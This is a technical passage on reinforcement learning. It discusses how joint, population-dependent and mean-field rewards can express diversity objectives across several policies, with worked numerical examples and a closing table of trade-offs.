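When the reward compares the policies at the same time, the scores of the two alternating pairs differ almost as much as possible. With independent stopping times, these pairs score almost the same, and the pair whose policies actually occupy different states scores much higher. The remaining gap of 0.002 between the alternating pairs is correct, because discounting gives slightly more weight to the state a policy visits first.

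This method gives only one reward per episode, so the estimates are noisy. It also relies on discounting. For average-reward occupancy measures, the program would have to stop each copy at a time drawn uniformly from a very long run, and the formula would hold only in the limit as the run's length goes to infinity.

Squared distance needs more data because it contains ‖ψ₁‖², the inner product of ψ₁ with itself. A single run of policy 1 gives one pair x₁, and the expected value of φ(x₁) · φ(x₁) is usually not ‖ψ₁‖². With one-hot features, the product is always 1. Two independent runs of the same policy solve this, because the expected value of φ(x₁) · φ(x₁′) is ψ₁ · ψ₁. With two runs of each policy, the payment

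[φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)] · [φ(x₁′) − φ(x₂′)]

has an expected value of exactly ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖².

If the program uses only one run of each policy and gives a reward of ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖², the pair (0.7, 0.2) in the two-action example scores 1.24 on average instead of 0.5. Two identical policies with p = 0.5 score 1 on average instead of 0, because two random draws from the same policy often differ.

If the reward is computed from a fixed number of runs, its expected value is a polynomial in the occupancy measures. Negative correlation and squared distance are such polynomials. Mutual information contains logarithms and the nearest-neighbour objective contains a minimum, so the expected reward cannot equal either of them exactly, though using more runs allows closer approximations.

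Recent methods for fine-tuning a single policy also score several independent samples together. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the average return of a group of trajectories by a measure of the group's diversity, and gives every trajectory in the group the same learning signal. It uses the term "set reinforcement learning" only for objectives that no fixed score of a single trajectory can reproduce for all policies. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) criticizes diversity bonuses because they can rank a policy with a lower reward above one with a higher reward. Its method instead draws a reward function at random and scores a group of actions by its best member. If each of m equally likely reward functions rewards a different action, the unique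 optimal policy picks each of those actions with probability 1/m, for any group of two or more. With only one reward function, a deterministic policy is still optimal. In both methods the samples come from one policy, so the variety comes from that policy's randomness. In the two-action example, a reward of 1 when two samples from the same policy differ has the expected value 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so a population in which every member maximized this reward would consist of identical policies.

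### What each policy may observe

A joint reward measures the diversity of separate policies only if each policy acts on its own state alone. If an ordinary learning program controls both copies and receives the joint state, policy 2 can use policy 1's position to go somewhere else. Policy 2's behaviour is then undefined on a robot without a partner.

Shared randomness causes the same problem even if neither policy observes the other's state. Suppose both policies receive the result of the same coin toss before each action. On heads they play (a, b), and on tails they play (b, a). The actions always differ, so the joint reward is 1, the maximum. But each policy takes action a half the time and action b otherwise, so their occupancy measures are identical. The formula with d₁(x) d₂(y) no longer holds, because it requires the two runs to be independent.

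With these restrictions, training becomes a team problem, in which several decision-makers share one reward but have different information. This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning on the joint state because the best joint action may require information that neither policy has. The preference reversal also makes the joint reward nonmonotonic, so QMIX can't represent it exactly.

The joint reward is fixed, but what each policy learns from is not. If policy 2 stays the same, policy 1's expected payment for stopping at x is

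Σ d₂(y) k(x, y),  summed over y.

For negative correlation, this is policy 1's gradient reward, which changes whenever policy 2 does. Policy 2 is now part of the environment, so the change occurs there instead of in the reward. The cycles and poor stopping points described in the previous section can still occur.

### A reward that depends on the population

The reward can take a summary of the policies' behavior as input, instead of the policies being run together. If D is the list of the policies' current occupancy measures, the reward is R(s, a; D). The designer chooses the formula R in advance, but D changes during training. The gradient reward φ(s, a) · (ψ₁ − ψ₂) has this form.

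With this extra input, rewards can be chosen so that the policies' returns sum to any set-level objective F. For example, suppose R gives each of the n policies a reward of F(D)/n for every state-action pair. Each occupancy measure sums to 1, so each policy's return is F(D)/n, and the n returns sum to F(D).

This reward is useless for training because all actions get the same reward at any given D, so a program that treats the current rewards as fixed can't use them to improve any policy. The gradient reward does show which actions raise F, but in general its returns don't add up to F.

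For several of the objectives in this reference, one reward formula can both add up to the objective and point in the direction that increases it. When the objective F is half the squared distance, policies with p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4 earn 0.12 and 0.06 under their gradient rewards, for a total of 0.18, which is twice F (0.09). The same factor of 2 holds for every pair of policies, and for negative correlation too, because doubling all the occupancy measures multiplies both objectives by four. Halving the gradient reward therefore gives the right total without changing the direction. For mutual information, the gradient rewards already add up to the objective.

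With this extra information, the reward is no longer fixed in the sense the proof uses, which is a fixed number for each state-action pair. The formula R stays the same and only its input changes, but if that were enough to make a reward fixed, the reward F(D)/n would make every objective a fixed reward, and there would be no point in asking whether a fixed reward can express diversity.

### The population's distribution as part of the state

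A designer can make the reward fixed again by including the population statistics in the state, as mean-field methods do for very large populations. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, describe the central idea as replacing many weakly interacting agents with one representative agent coupled to the population's distribution. They stress that probability distributions become part of the decision problem's state, so the reformulation does more than make the problem smaller.

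In such a problem, the state at time t is the distribution mₜ, which gives the share of the population in each ordinary state. A central planner chooses a rule for how agents act in each ordinary state, and the rule determines the next distribution. Any function of mₜ can then serve as a fixed Markov reward. For instance, using the entropy of mₜ as the reward encourages the population to spread out at each moment.

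This doesn't yet give a diverse set of policies, because a single representative agent stands for the whole population and every member follows the same rule. To describe different policies, the distribution must also include the index, so that mₜ(s, z) is the share of the population that has index z and is in state s. The mutual information between index and state at time t is then a fixed reward.

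However, the problem with timing returns in the environment with states A and B, where the two policies that alternate out of phase are in different states at every step after the start. At each of those steps, their mutual information is therefore log 2, the maximum for two policies, although their discounted occupancy measures are almost the same.

To measure occupancy instead, the state can also store each policy's discounted occupancy so far. The reward at each step is then the amount by which the latest visits increase F. For squared distance, which is zero before any visits, these rewards add up to F. This works like a history-dependent reward, except that the history covers the whole population. The planner may change its rule from one step to the next, but the resulting occupancy measures still satisfy the flow constraints, so each has a stationary policy that produces it.

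Every set-level objective defined for these partial totals can thus be written as a fixed Markov reward, but the state space becomes very large. Suppose an environment has ten states and the program rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1. One policy then has 92,378 possible distributions over the states, and two policies have about 8.5 billion possible pairs, even before the program stores any past occupancy. Carmona and Laurière present learning algorithms that divide the space of distributions into a grid, and such a grid quickly grows large.

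The planner also needs the distribution of every policy, which a single robot can't observe. If the same random events affect all the copies, such as a gust of wind, the distribution itself becomes random. Carmona and Laurière note that shared randomness can keep even an infinitely large population correlated. The populations in this reference avoid that difficulty because each policy has its own copy of the environment and its own random events.

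The table lists what each additional input makes possible and what it costs.

| Inputs to the reward | What becomes expressible | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Own state and action, and the policy's index | A chosen role for each policy | Freedom to swap roles |
| The same inputs, with several rewards and lower bounds | Any set of acceptable deterministic populations with distinct occupancy measures | The ability to exclude stochastic clones that lie between acceptable populations, and any ranking |
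| States of all copies at the same time | Being in different places at the same moment | Independence from timing, and separate training |
| State-action pairs at independent stopping times | Negative correlation, and squared distance with two runs of each policy | Separate training and frequent rewards |
| Current statistics of the population | Every set-level objective | A fixed number for each state-action pair |
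| The population's distribution and past occupancy, as part of the state | Every set-level objective defined for partial occupancy | A small state space, and policies that can train on their own observations alone |
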